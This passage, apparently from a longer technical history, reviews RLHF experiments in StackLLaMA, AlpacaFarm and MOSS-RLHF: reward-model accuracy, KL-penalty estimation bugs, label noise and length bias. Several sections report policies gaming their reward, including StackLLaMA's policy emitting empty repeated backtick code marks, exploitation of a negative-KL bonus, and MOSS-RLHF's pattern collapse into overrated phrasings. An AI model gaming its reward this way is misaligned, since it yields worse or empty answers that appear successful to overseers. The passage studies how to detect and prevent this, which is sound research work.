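With 50,000 test pairs, chance would shift the reward model's accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The accuracy is a little lower than the 72% that trlX's reward model reached on Anthropic's data, and which answer is preferred must be nearly random for some Stack Exchange pairs.

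The reward model ranks the worse of two answers higher about one time in three, so a policy can't learn much from it on a single question. Over many answers, how much the policy learns depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes, which can't be determined from its accuracy alone. If the mistakes are random, they largely cancel out. In 100 comparisons, 67 push the policy in the right direction and 33 in the wrong one, so training is noisy but makes progress. If the model consistently overrates some feature, such as length or the presence of code, more data won't help, and PPO will steer the policy towards that feature.

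Scores for different questions are also hard to compare. Both answers in a training pair belong to the same question, so nothing in training stops the reward model from scoring every answer to one question above every answer to another. But PPO mixes questions in a batch, and the value model has to learn which questions bring high scores regardless of the answer. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL users suggests subtracting the score the question gets on its own when the question dominates the score.

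The 67% also applies only to answers that people wrote on Stack Exchange, while PPO needs scores for a language model's answers. Rosset and colleagues tested the released reward model on 17,622 pairs of answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web. It agreed with the human preference in 56.1% of pairs, while always choosing the longer answer would have agreed in 56.7%. The questions came from outside Stack Exchange, which accounts for some of the drop, but the result is still poor for a model meant to judge machine-written answers.

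Rosset and colleagues also tested the model on Stack Exchange questions. They mixed each question's own answers, between three and four on average, with about 40 answers to related questions, and each model ranked them all. They scored each model by the mean reciprocal rank of the top-voted answer, which is 100 if that answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

| Ranking method | Mean reciprocal rank |
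|---|---|
| Longest answer first | 15.0 |
| StackLLaMA reward model, 7 billion parameters | 26.8 |
| Rosset and colleagues' small model, trained on votes only | 31.2 |
| GPT-4 | 45.5 |
| The same small model, also trained on off-topic answers | 64.3 |

Answers on Stack Exchange nearly always address the question, so a reward model trained only on votes gets few examples of irrelevant answers and little training in scoring them lower. The test favours the model in the last row, which was trained on the same kind of off-topic answers. The weakness still matters for PPO, because a policy can drift off topic and the reward model trained only on votes would often fail to penalise it.

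Rosset and colleagues also found that their own votes-only model gave low scores to ChatGPT's answers, although human judges preferred those answers to the top-voted human ones by 57% to 43%. If StackLLaMA's reward model had the same bias, it would have pushed the policy away from a style of answer that people liked.

### PPO over a frozen base

In the PPO stage, the team trained only the policy's LoRA matrices. The underlying supervised model stayed frozen in 8 bits and also served as the reference model, which saved memory.

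All three stages used the same layout, with "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" before the answer. A different layout in the last stage would have given the reward model text in a format it wasn't trained on. Because the reward model's scores have no natural zero, the script lets the user subtract a fixed baseline from each one.

### Failed runs and repeated code marks

*StackLLaMA* reports that the model in its public demo came after "many experiments, failed runs and hyper-parameter sweeps".

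One kind of failure began with a sudden jump in the reward. The researchers read the answers behind such a jump and found mostly repeated sets of three backticks, which Markdown uses to mark the start and end of a code block. Stack Exchange answers with code usually rank higher than those without it, and the reward model had learned this pattern.

That could happen even if nothing went wrong in the reward model's training. Suppose that when only one of two answers contains code, it wins 75% of the time. A reward model that scores answers only on whether they contain code marks would then be right on three quarters of those pairs. This shortcut works well on answers written by Stack Exchange users, who usually put something useful between the marks. But a policy trained with PPO can produce the marks alone and be rewarded for an empty answer, which is an extreme case of over-optimization.

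The team saw this fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to prevent it in general. The penalty is large for the first few repetitions. With β at 0.1, a token to which the policy gives a probability of 99% and the reference model 1% lowers the reward by 0.46 points. But language models tend to continue a repetition once it starts. If the reference model comes to give the next set of backticks a probability of 90%, each further token lowers the reward by only about 0.01. The total penalty for a long run of backticks may therefore be little more than for a short one.

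Such a jump looks like success on a graph. The *Training FAQ* advises users to read what the model writes, since some faults that are obvious in the text are hard to see in the metrics.

### How the KL penalty can turn into a bonus

TRL users also had a problem with the KL penalty. KL divergence can't be negative, but in some runs TRL reported a negative value, and those runs often failed.

The program estimates the KL divergence by averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, or log-ratio, over the tokens in the answer. An exact calculation would mean going through the whole vocabulary at every position. Over many tokens the estimate comes close to the true value, provided that the program drew them at random from the policy's own probabilities. RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* likewise explains that, in a related training method, one sampled token gives an unbiased estimate, which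 equals the true value only on average.

Consider a policy with two possible next tokens, "continue" and "end". It gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The log-ratios are

continue: log(0.5 / 0.7) = −0.336

end: log(0.5 / 0.3) = +0.511

When tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities, each comes up half the time, so the true KL divergence is the average, 0.5 × (−0.336) + 0.5 × 0.511 = +0.087. If the user sets a minimum answer length, the program blocks "end" and always picks "continue" until the answer reaches that length, so the measured value is −0.336 every time.

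The penalty is β times this negative value, so subtracting it increases the reward. With β at 0.1, each forced token adds 0.034 points, or 1.08 points over a minimum length of 32 tokens. When the reward model gives one answer a 67% chance of being better than another, their scores differ by only about 0.7 points.

The bonus also grows as the policy moves further from the reference model:

| Policy's probability of "continue" | True KL | Measured KL with "end" blocked | Bonus per token at β = 0.1 |
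|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (same as the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | −0.336 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.794 | −1.946 | 0.195 |
| 0.01 | 1.139 | −4.248 | 0.425 |

The penalty should keep the policy near its starting point, but here it rewards the policy for drifting away. PPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so it doesn't follow this bonus directly. It makes tokens more probable if large bonuses came after them, which can lead the policy to contexts where it gives a high probability to ending the text but is prevented from doing so. Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a flaw is often much easier for a model than learning the behavior that the reward model scores highly.

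Top-k sampling, which picks only from the k most probable tokens, can have the same effect. Suppose k is 2, and the policy gives its two leading tokens 0.3 each while the reference model gives them 0.45 each. Every sampled token then has a log-ratio of log(0.3 / 0.45), or −0.405. The true KL divergence is at least 0.31, because the policy has moved 30% of its probability to the remaining tokens, which top-k sampling never picks.

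Programs that adjust β automatically to keep the measured KL divergence near a target make the problem harder to correct. A negative value is below any sensible target, so they weaken the penalty just when the policy has drifted too far.

The remedy is to sample from the policy's unmodified probabilities. The *Training FAQ* recommends turning off the minimum length, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling, which, like top-k, drops the least probable tokens. A maximum length is harmless because every token before the cut-off still comes from the policy's probabilities. The advice is easy to miss because people often use these settings to get better text from a finished model. The FAQ also suggests keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10.

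TRL eventually added a warning for when the measured KL divergence turned negative, which named the generation settings as a possible cause. In *Unstable PPO training*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user training Google's Gemma 2B received this warning with a measured KL divergence of −5,529.82. The average ratio between the new and old token probabilities had also exceeded 2 × 10^15, against a limit of 10. The run then broke down and produced invalid numbers.

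The user's attempted fixes included a minimum answer length, which could only have made a sampling problem worse, and a lower learning rate, which only delayed the failure. Probability ratios that large suggest that the decoding settings were not the only problem, and later work on OpenAI's original code traced some cases of negative KL to the optimizer.

### No test against the supervised model

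The StackLLaMA team released a demo, trained weights and a complete set of scripts, but published no measured comparison between the PPO model and the supervised model it started from. *StackLlama* ends by describing evaluation against other models as the next step in any real use. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) present the final model in its card, *Llama-se-rl-peft*, as a demonstration that a model can learn to write answers that Stack Exchange users would rate more highly. They give no test results and warn that the model's answers may be wrong or copied word for word from the training data.

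As with StableVicuna, the supervised stage alone could have produced the good answers in the demo. A higher reward is also weak evidence that PPO helped, given the reward model's performance on WebGPT's answers.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to a proper test. They trained LLaMA 7B with LoRA on the same processed data, using eight A100s, and compared PPO with their own method, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA). APA drops PPO's clipped ratio and minimises a squared error instead:

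loss = average over tokens of ( log π(a) − log π_ref(a) − A / λ )²

A is the advantage of token a, and λ sets how far the policy may move from the reference model. If a token's advantage is 0.05 and λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the token about 1.65 (e^0.5) times its original probability.

On the Stack Exchange data, APA reached a higher reward than PPO at a similar KL divergence, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of both the PPO model and the supervised model. Zhu and colleagues compared their own method with PPO at trlX's default settings, so some of the lead may reflect how well those settings suited the task. They also limited answers to 128 tokens, which is short for an explanation that includes code. They draw conclusions about APA's advantage over PPO but say little about how much PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning.

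In Microsoft's experiments with PPO and LoRA on Stack Exchange data, the PPO policy did slightly worse than the supervised model. Hugging Face's model might have done better, since the team had searched through many settings to find it. Later in 2023, Hugging Face used the same data to demonstrate DPO.

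## AlpacaFarm: comparing PPO with other methods on simulated feedback

In May 2023, a group at Stanford University published AlpacaFarm, which compared PPO with the supervised model it started from and provided the tools to repeat the comparison cheaply. StackLLaMA had no such test. AlpacaFarm is a simulator in which OpenAI's models replace the people who compare answers, in both training and testing. It also includes working code for PPO and several alternatives. In a talk about the project, Dubois and colleagues remarked that reinforcement learning was hard to get working.

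### The data and the simulated annotators

The instructions came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers by OpenAI's Davinci003. The team used 42,000 of them:

- 10,000 instructions with their answers, for SFT
- 10,000 instructions for preference pairs, with both answers written by the SFT model
- 20,000 instructions without answers, for PPO and other methods that generate their own
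- 2,000 instructions for development and tuning.

Every method started from the same model, LLaMA 7B after SFT on the first 10,000 examples.

To label the pairs, the team built 13 simulated annotators, each a prompt to an OpenAI model. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. The prompts differed in format, number of worked examples and number of pairs judged at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts included an instruction to prefer long or short answers. The models tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the team shuffled the order.

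The team also flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. The program does this by deciding half of the labels with a coin toss, since half of the tosses will match the label the model would have given. Only the other half need a paid model, which cuts the price from $12 to $6 per 1,000 labels, compared with $300 for human labels.

For comparison, the team hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, keeping the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 70% of the time. Without the flipped labels, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three workers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a worker outside the three. Flipping 25% of the labels would lower the simulated figure to about 57.5% (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35%). The comparison slightly favours the simulator, because the team dropped one worker for agreeing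 with GPT-4 only about half the time. That worker may have been careless, but a careful person with unusual tastes could also have failed the check.

The test set has 805 instructions from five public collections: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from OpenAssistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. A model's score is its win rate against Davinci003, as judged by the 13 simulated annotators with no labels flipped. To check whether the test set resembled real use, Dubois and colleagues compared it with 200 instructions that people had typed into a public Alpaca demo. They say the demo received about 300,000 queries in a week. Across 11 systems, win rates on the two sets were closely correlated (R² = 0.97).

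One experiment in the simulator costs about $70, of which $60 pays for 10,000 training labels and $10 for testing one model. With crowdworkers, the labels cost $3,000 and each test costs $242.

### The methods and their scores

The first version of AlpacaFarm compared PPO with five other methods, three of which also use a reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the SFT model writes n answers to each instruction and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, with no further training of the policy. Expert iteration fine-tunes the SFT model on answers picked this way. Quark sorts the policy's answers by reward, trains on the top group and repeats this over many rounds.

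The remaining two methods learn directly from the preference pairs. Binary FeedME continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair. Binary reward conditioning trains on both answers, each marked as preferred or not, and then gives the model the "preferred" marker when it answers new instructions.

In a later version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues added Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

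For the methods the team itself trained, the first column below shows results for models trained on simulated labels and judged by simulated annotators. The second shows results for models trained on human labels and judged by people.

| Method or model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | |
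| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on all 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | 35.6% | |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% | |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the biggest difference, raising LLaMA's human win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO added another 10.8 points, a clear gain given standard errors of about 1.7 points.

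PPO's lead over best-of-n is less certain. It is only 1.8 points in simulation, and the 4.4-point lead with human judges is less than twice the combined standard error. The human score in the best-of-n row is probably for best-of-16 rather than best-of-1024, because Dubois and colleagues elsewhere report a 51% human win rate for best-of-16 and call it the best result without PPO. Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights, so its gain over SFT must come from the reward model's choices, which means the reward model had learned something useful from only 10,000 pairs. However, best-of-16 has to generate 16 answers for every one the user sees.

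Expert iteration, which trains the model on best-of-n answers, scored 3 to 5 points below best-of-n. Quark's rewards rose during training, but its models were no better than the SFT model.

Neither FeedME nor reward conditioning improved on SFT, which Dubois and colleagues took as a sign that a reward model might be important. DPO's result weakens that argument, because it matched PPO in simulation without a reward model. The team did not test DPO with human judges, so this comparison can't show whether it would also have matched PPO's 55.1%.

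PPO reached its best results in under two hours of training on eight A100s, or less than 16 GPU-hours. FeedME and reward conditioning took less than an hour. Expert iteration took about five hours, including four to generate the answers. One pass of DPO took under three hours on four A100s, or less than 12 GPU-hours, so it did not save much computing time compared with PPO.

### Checking the rankings

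The simulator is only useful for choosing a method if its ranking matches the human one. In that case a researcher can compare many methods on simulated labels and pay for human labels once, to train the winner. Dubois and colleagues measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1.

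Ten systems in the table have both human and simulated scores, and the two rankings differ only in the order of two pairs. People ranked PPO above ChatGPT, while the simulated annotators put ChatGPT well ahead. People also ranked SFT on 10,000 examples above SFT on 52,000, and the simulated annotators did the reverse. Four systems are therefore one rank off, so Σd² = 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/990 ≈ 0.98.

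That figure slightly overstates how good the simulator is. Four of the ten systems are GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and plain LLaMA, which the team did not train, so they can't show whether training on simulated labels gives the same ranking as training on human ones. Almost any judge would also put GPT-4 first and plain LLaMA last. The correlation for the other six systems is 0.94. Even with only six systems, a match this close is unlikely to be luck, because two random rankings of six would be identical, or differ by a single swap of neighbours, less than 1% of the time.

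### How the team got PPO to work

The team started from OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code and made two important changes. The first was to how the code rescales advantages. PPO programs commonly subtract the mean from the advantages and divide by the standard deviation. Existing code did this separately for each minibatch, the part of a batch used for one update, which made training unstable when minibatches were small.

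Suppose, as an extreme example, that a minibatch contains only two tokens, with advantages of 3 and 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the rescaled advantages are +1 and −1. PPO will then make the second token less probable, even though it turned out better than expected. Dubois and colleagues instead rescaled the advantages over the whole batch of 512 answers, where the mean is much steadier.

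The second change was to start the value model from the reward model, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, rather than from the SFT model. In preliminary runs, this worked much better for raising the reward.

AlpacaFarm's code also guards against the negative KL values that troubled TRL users by counting any token's log-ratio below zero as zero. The penalty can then never turn into a reward for drifting away from the reference model, but it is too large on average. In the earlier example with the tokens "continue" and "end", the average would rise from the true 0.087 to 0.255. Sun and colleagues compared LoRA runs with and without the safeguard and found little difference, with win rates of 47.5% and 46.7% respectively.

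The other settings were fairly ordinary. The program made two passes over each batch of 512 answers, in minibatches of 256. The learning rate peaked at 10⁻⁵ and fell to zero over the run. Both γ and λ were 1, which reduces bias but adds noise.

The full run lasted 390 steps, or ten passes over the 20,000 instructions. The best models appeared after 40 to 80 steps, within about two passes. The model at the end of the run was worse, even though its reward was higher.

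Sun and colleagues report that the AlpacaFarm team selected models by simulated win rate, and that the PPO model it released had trained for only 20 steps. This may not be the model that scored 55.1% with human judges, because the AlpacaFarm paper's figures on answer length for PPO with human labels cover steps 40, 80 and 200. A $10 simulated test makes it practical to compare many checkpoints, which few open projects could have done with human judges.

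Tuning was limited. Each method had at least three runs, and Dubois and colleagues caution that more careful tuning might change how PPO compares with expert iteration and Quark.

### Noisy labels and over-optimization

The team also looked at how quality changed as they pushed the reward higher, either by training PPO for more steps or by sampling more answers in best-of-n. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell, the same over-optimization pattern that Gao and colleagues had found. The curves had a similar shape with the noisy simulated labels.

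When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels and judged the outputs, AlpacaFarm's results contradicted those obtained with people. Win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 appeared much better than PPO. Yet some single GPT-4 prompts did better than the pool of 13 simulated annotators on the usual measure of annotator quality, agreement with the human majority. The best agreed 68% of the time.

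What GPT-4 lacked was inconsistency. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three:

| Annotator | Share of annotations that differed |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| Pool of 13, no flipped labels | 26% |
| People | 35% |
| Pool of 13, 25% of labels flipped | 43% |

AlpacaFarm suggests that inconsistent labels cause over-optimization by making the reward model worse. If a quarter of the labels on 10,000 pairs are flipped, about 2,500 are wrong, and the reward model will learn some of these errors as if they were preferences. When best-of-n picks from four answers, such an error may not raise the score of any of them. When it picks from 1,024, there is a good chance that the top-scoring answer is one whose score was raised by an error.

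In further tests with best-of-n sampling, adding random flips to the single GPT-4 prompt's labels produced over-optimization, while using all 13 annotators without flips did not. The random noise therefore mattered more than the variety of prompts and models.

The resemblance to the human curves is partly by design, however. The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates at which over-optimization appeared. The simulator is therefore not independent evidence that noise in human labels causes over-optimization. In the GPT-4 experiment, GPT-4 provided the labels and judged the results using the same prompt, so a model could have raised its win rate by learning to exploit GPT-4's particular preferences.

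Relying on GPT-4 feedback could mislead other open projects about how long to train. A group that used GPT-4 both to label preferences and to evaluate the model would have seen no reason to stop early, and might then have used the same training schedule with human labels, where training that long makes the model worse.

### Longer answers

PPO made the answers much longer. These are the average lengths on the test instructions:

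| Model | Characters per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 278 |
| ChatGPT, with a length limit | 333 |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 565 |
| PPO, human labels, 40 steps | 683 |
| PPO, human labels, 80 steps | 624 |
| PPO, human labels, 200 steps | 496 |
| PPO, simulated labels, 20 steps | 638 |
| PPO, simulated labels, 80 steps | 863 |

(The main text of the paper gives PPO's average as 637 tokens, but the table in its appendix shows that the unit is characters.)

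People chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators 64%. Both also preferred answers with lists, people 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%. A reward model trained on such labels will tend to score long answers highly, a bias that later studies examined in other open reward models. Some of the added length may be useful, because the SFT model's answers were often very short. When asked about common causes of stress, it only listed five, whereas the PPO model explained each one.

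But longer answers leave more room for mistakes. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model answered that the German people had made it. The PPO model trained on human labels wrote a paragraph of history that called Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, a mayor. The PPO model trained on simulated labels wrote that the Romans had conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether PPO had improved the models' knowledge or faithfulness.

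Sun and colleagues later measured this with the released models. They had each model write biographies of 183 people, then used a program to split each biography into single facts and check them. The share of correct facts fell from 39.7% for the SFT model to 34.5% for the PPO model, while the average number of facts per biography rose from 19.3 to 37.1. The average number of correct facts per biography therefore rose from about 8 to 13, but the number of false ones doubled from about 12 to 24.

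### The win over ChatGPT

Length also explains the most surprising result in the comparison, that people rated the 7-billion-parameter PPO model above ChatGPT. The judges preferred longer answers, and ChatGPT's averaged 333 characters, about half the length of the PPO model's. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters because it normally wrote much longer answers than their own models, which were limited to 300 tokens.

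AlpacaEval, a benchmark the group developed from AlpacaFarm, shows how much the length limit mattered. Without it, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with Davinci003, while the PPO model won 44%. AlpacaEval uses a slightly different simulated annotator, but that could hardly explain a 45-point gap. Dubois and colleagues say the length limit probably explains PPO's win.

Even with the limit, the win was narrow. The judges compared each model only with Davinci003, and the scores of 55.1% and 52.9% differ by less than the combined standard error. This doesn't affect PPO's gain over the SFT model, although the extra length probably contributed to that gain too.

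### Models trained on simulated labels

The rankings show that the simulator can help to choose a method. Whether it can also produce a good model is a separate matter, which Dubois and colleagues tested by showing people the answers of PPO models trained on simulated labels:

| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, labels from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
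| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated labels | 43% |

When people judged the answers, PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels was no better than SFT, although the simulated judges had put it about 10 points ahead. GPT-4's more consistent labels produced a better model, even though they had hidden over-optimization. The researchers describe a trade-off in which the labels that best reproduce the difficulties of human feedback also train worse models. They recommend the noisy labels for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

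The result also casts some doubt on the simulated judges. When Sun and colleagues tested the released PPO model, which was trained on human labels, the simulated judges gave it a win rate of 46.7%. This was almost the same as the 46.8% for PPO trained on simulated labels, but people had scored PPO at 55% with human labels and 43% with simulated ones. The released checkpoint may differ from the one people judged, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it suggests that the simulated judges could distinguish PPO from SFT but missed a large difference between two PPO models.

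Their scores also depended on the version of the annotators. After an update in June 2023, the released PPO model scored 49.25% on AlpacaFarm's leaderboard instead of 46.6%. This difference was larger than PPO's lead over best-of-n in simulation. The simulated annotators also favoured answers from the model that powered them. This may be why ChatGPT and GPT-4, which together powered nine of the 13 annotators, each scored about 9 points higher with simulated annotators than with human ones.

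The PPO settings did not carry over from the simulator either. The team used a KL coefficient of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model reaches 20 over a whole answer, the penalty is 0.4 points with human labels and 0.04 with simulated ones.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the reward model's scores and to when training stops. Flipping labels shrinks the scale. When a quarter of the labels are flipped, even a clearly better answer wins only 75% of the time, so the best-fitting score gap is log(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.1 points. Without flips, the gap could grow much larger. But human labels are noisy too, and in the team's plots the average rewards span about one point with human labels and only slightly less with simulated ones. Scale alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

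This limited the simulator's value for people struggling with PPO, since much of their difficulty was in choosing settings such as the KL penalty. A group that tuned PPO on AlpacaFarm's simulated labels and then switched to human labels would have started with a KL penalty ten times weaker than the one the Stanford team chose for human labels.

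## MOSS-RLHF: which parts of PPO prevent collapse

In July 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance published a report on which PPO settings keep training stable. The StackLLaMA team had found a working model by searching through settings, and the AlpacaFarm team by making two important changes to OpenAI's code. Zheng's team tested the parts of PPO separately to see how each affected training, then combined the best choices into a version called PPO-max. MOSS-RLHF is named after MOSS, Fudan's earlier open-source chatbot.

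### Models, data and machines

The team trained one reward model for English and one for Chinese. The English model started from LLaMA 7B and was trained on 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 118,000 about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. The Chinese model started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of LLaMA 7B with further training on Chinese text. Professional annotators labelled 39,000 Chinese pairs, and the team used 30,000 of them for training.

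Both reward models also learned to predict the text of the preferred answer:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) − log p(y_w | x)

The first term is the usual comparison loss. In the second term, p is the probability the network assigns to the preferred answer when used as an ordinary language model. The report prints this term with a plus sign, which is presumably a misprint because it would make preferred answers less probable.

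The experiments on PPO itself used a Chinese policy. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenChineseLLaMA on a million instruction examples, then ran PPO on 20,000 prompts that tested helpfulness and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. These were the main settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Answers sampled per batch | 128 |
| Answers per update | 32 |
| Learning rate, policy | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate, value model | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
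| Warm-up | first 10% of steps |
| Each machine | eight 80 GB A100s, 1 TB of RAM |

The policy's learning rate was a twentieth of AlpacaFarm's peak rate. The team compared settings using a random subset of the prompts and ended each run once the pattern was clear, so the runs don't show how good a model each setting could have produced.

According to the project's code page, *MOSS RLHF*, the group released its PPO code, both reward models, and the English models from before and after PPO. It withheld the Chinese SFT model that the comparisons started from, so outsiders could run the code but not repeat those experiments exactly.

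### Pattern collapse

Zheng and colleagues first ran plain PPO. The training loss converged and the reward kept rising, as in a healthy run, but when people and GPT-4 judged the answers, higher rewards did not correspond to better answers. The policy had settled into a few fixed ways of answering that the reward model overrated. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern collapse, a form of over-optimization in which the answers also become more alike.

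The team also tracked the spread of rewards on held-out prompts. The distribution kept its shape during the stable part of training but had a long tail of extreme scores after the collapse. An average hides this kind of change. If 10 out of 100 answers gain 10 points each and the rest stay the same, the average rises by one point, just as it would if every answer gained one point.

Zheng and colleagues argue that different prompts have different upper limits on the reward, so the best model should appear before the collapse. This fits AlpacaFarm's results, where the best models came early in the run.

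### What to watch instead of the reward

The team compared good runs with bad ones to find measurements that could reveal a collapse without human judges. They settled on three: the KL divergence from the reference model, the average length of the answers, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log π(y_t) )

T is the number of tokens in the answer and π(y_t) is the probability the policy gave to the t-th token. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the policy had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.11.

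In the collapsed runs, answers consistently grew longer and perplexity fell. A policy that has found a phrase the reward model scores highly becomes nearly certain of each next word. StackLLaMA's strings of repeated backticks would probably have produced the same changes. All three measurements take almost no extra computation because PPO already computes the probabilities they need.

There was some theoretical basis for watching the KL divergence between the policy and the initial model. Bai and colleagues had found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence. They explained this by considering a small change of size s to the policy. The KL divergence grows with s² because it is zero, its minimum, when the two models are identical. The reward has no minimum there, so it grows with s, which is proportional to √KL. Doubling the gain in reward should therefore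 take about four times the KL divergence.

Zheng and colleagues found this relation weak in smaller models such as theirs, so a run that departs from it is not necessarily suspect. Bai and colleagues had also had more trouble with small models, and stopped some runs early when training became unstable.

The reward model's accuracy was also an unreliable guide to PPO's results. It nearly levelled off after 200 of 1,000 training steps, but PPO performed poorly when the team started from the 200-step reward model.

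These measurements can catch a serious failure, but Zheng and colleagues could not use them to rank two models of similar quality. The measurements are also biased towards some remedies. A KL penalty will lower the measured KL divergence whether or not it improves the answers, so a flat curve is weaker evidence for the penalty than it looks. An increase in answer length is also ambiguous, because longer answers can be better.

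### Rescaling and clipping the rewards

Several of the settings came from older work on reinforcement learning. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) had traced much of PPO's advantage to small coding choices, including reward scaling, reward clipping and gradient clipping. Its experiments did not involve language models, so Zheng and colleagues tested these details again.

Reward scaling divides each reward by a running standard deviation. Reward normalization also subtracts the mean, and clipping then cuts off anything beyond a limit δ:

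new reward = clip( (r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ )

Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the last one got its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3.54.

| Raw reward | Scaled | Normalized | Normalized and clipped at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | −0.85 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.57 | −0.57 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
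| 10 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 0.30 |

Scaling the rewards does not change how far the last answer is ahead of the others relative to the spread. With clipping, its reward is no higher than that of any other answer clearly above average.

Reward scaling did not help in the experiments. Training followed much the same course with and without it, and collapsed in both cases. Later that year, the trlX team recommended this kind of scaling, but alongside early stopping and a KL penalty.

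Normalizing rewards and clipping them tightly kept training stable for a while, but at δ = 0.3, KL divergence, response length and perplexity still drifted steadily. Zheng and colleagues took this drift to mean that the policy would collapse later. If the normalized rewards follow a bell curve, a limit of 0.3 also clips about three quarters of them, so the policy learns little more than whether an answer was above or below average.

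Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards late in training, but human judges did not necessarily prefer the results. The team could not find the best limit in a reasonable number of runs. They recommend combining a loose limit with another restraint on the policy.

The same operations can apply to the advantages. A tight limit on advantages had a similar effect to a tight limit on rewards, but the right limit was harder to find, so the team preferred to apply the operations to the rewards. Their code normalized advantages within each minibatch, which the AlpacaFarm team had blamed for instability with small minibatches.

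A newcomer who used all of these recommended safeguards at once could have made training less stable, because limits on the advantages conflicted with limits on the value model's loss. Only two of the combinations the team describes converged: reward scaling with a clipped value loss, and normalizing and clipping only the rewards and advantages.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty made the biggest difference. Applying it at every token with a coefficient of 0.05 stopped the policy from drifting late in training and let it train for much longer. Zheng and colleagues also report that the answers improved considerably while the KL divergence stayed close to zero.

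Bai and colleagues had used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. Under the reward model, an answer that leads by 0.1 points has a 52.5% chance of being the better one. With a coefficient of 0.05, a KL divergence of 100 would subtract 5 points, enough to give a very good answer the score of a very bad one.

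Other projects' results fall between or beyond these two. *SuperHF* in the table is a 2023 paper that presents an alternative to PPO and also reports tuning an ordinary RLHF run.

| Source | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | Little effect, perhaps unnecessary |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0 to 2 | Best at about 0.01 to 0.02; poor at 0 and at 2 |
| Dubois and colleagues | 0.02 and 0.002 | Chosen for human and simulated labels respectively |
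| Zheng and colleagues | 0.05 | Critical for stability |
| *SuperHF* (2023) | 0 to 0.4 | Best at 0.2; unstable at low values |

The numbers are only loosely comparable because the right coefficient depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary. In the *SuperHF* runs, removing the penalty lowered the reward from −1.85 at a coefficient of 0.2 to −2.86. A policy that is merely exploiting its reward model should get a higher reward, so those runs must have failed in some other way.

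Reward model size probably explains part of the disagreement with Anthropic, whose main reward model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Fudan's. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) later tested this with reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. As the penalty weakened, overall performance dropped sharply with the smaller model but remained good with the larger one. Anthropic had also trained its reward model on the same kind of text that its largest policies produced. Open projects with small reward models and borrowed preference data needed the penalty more.

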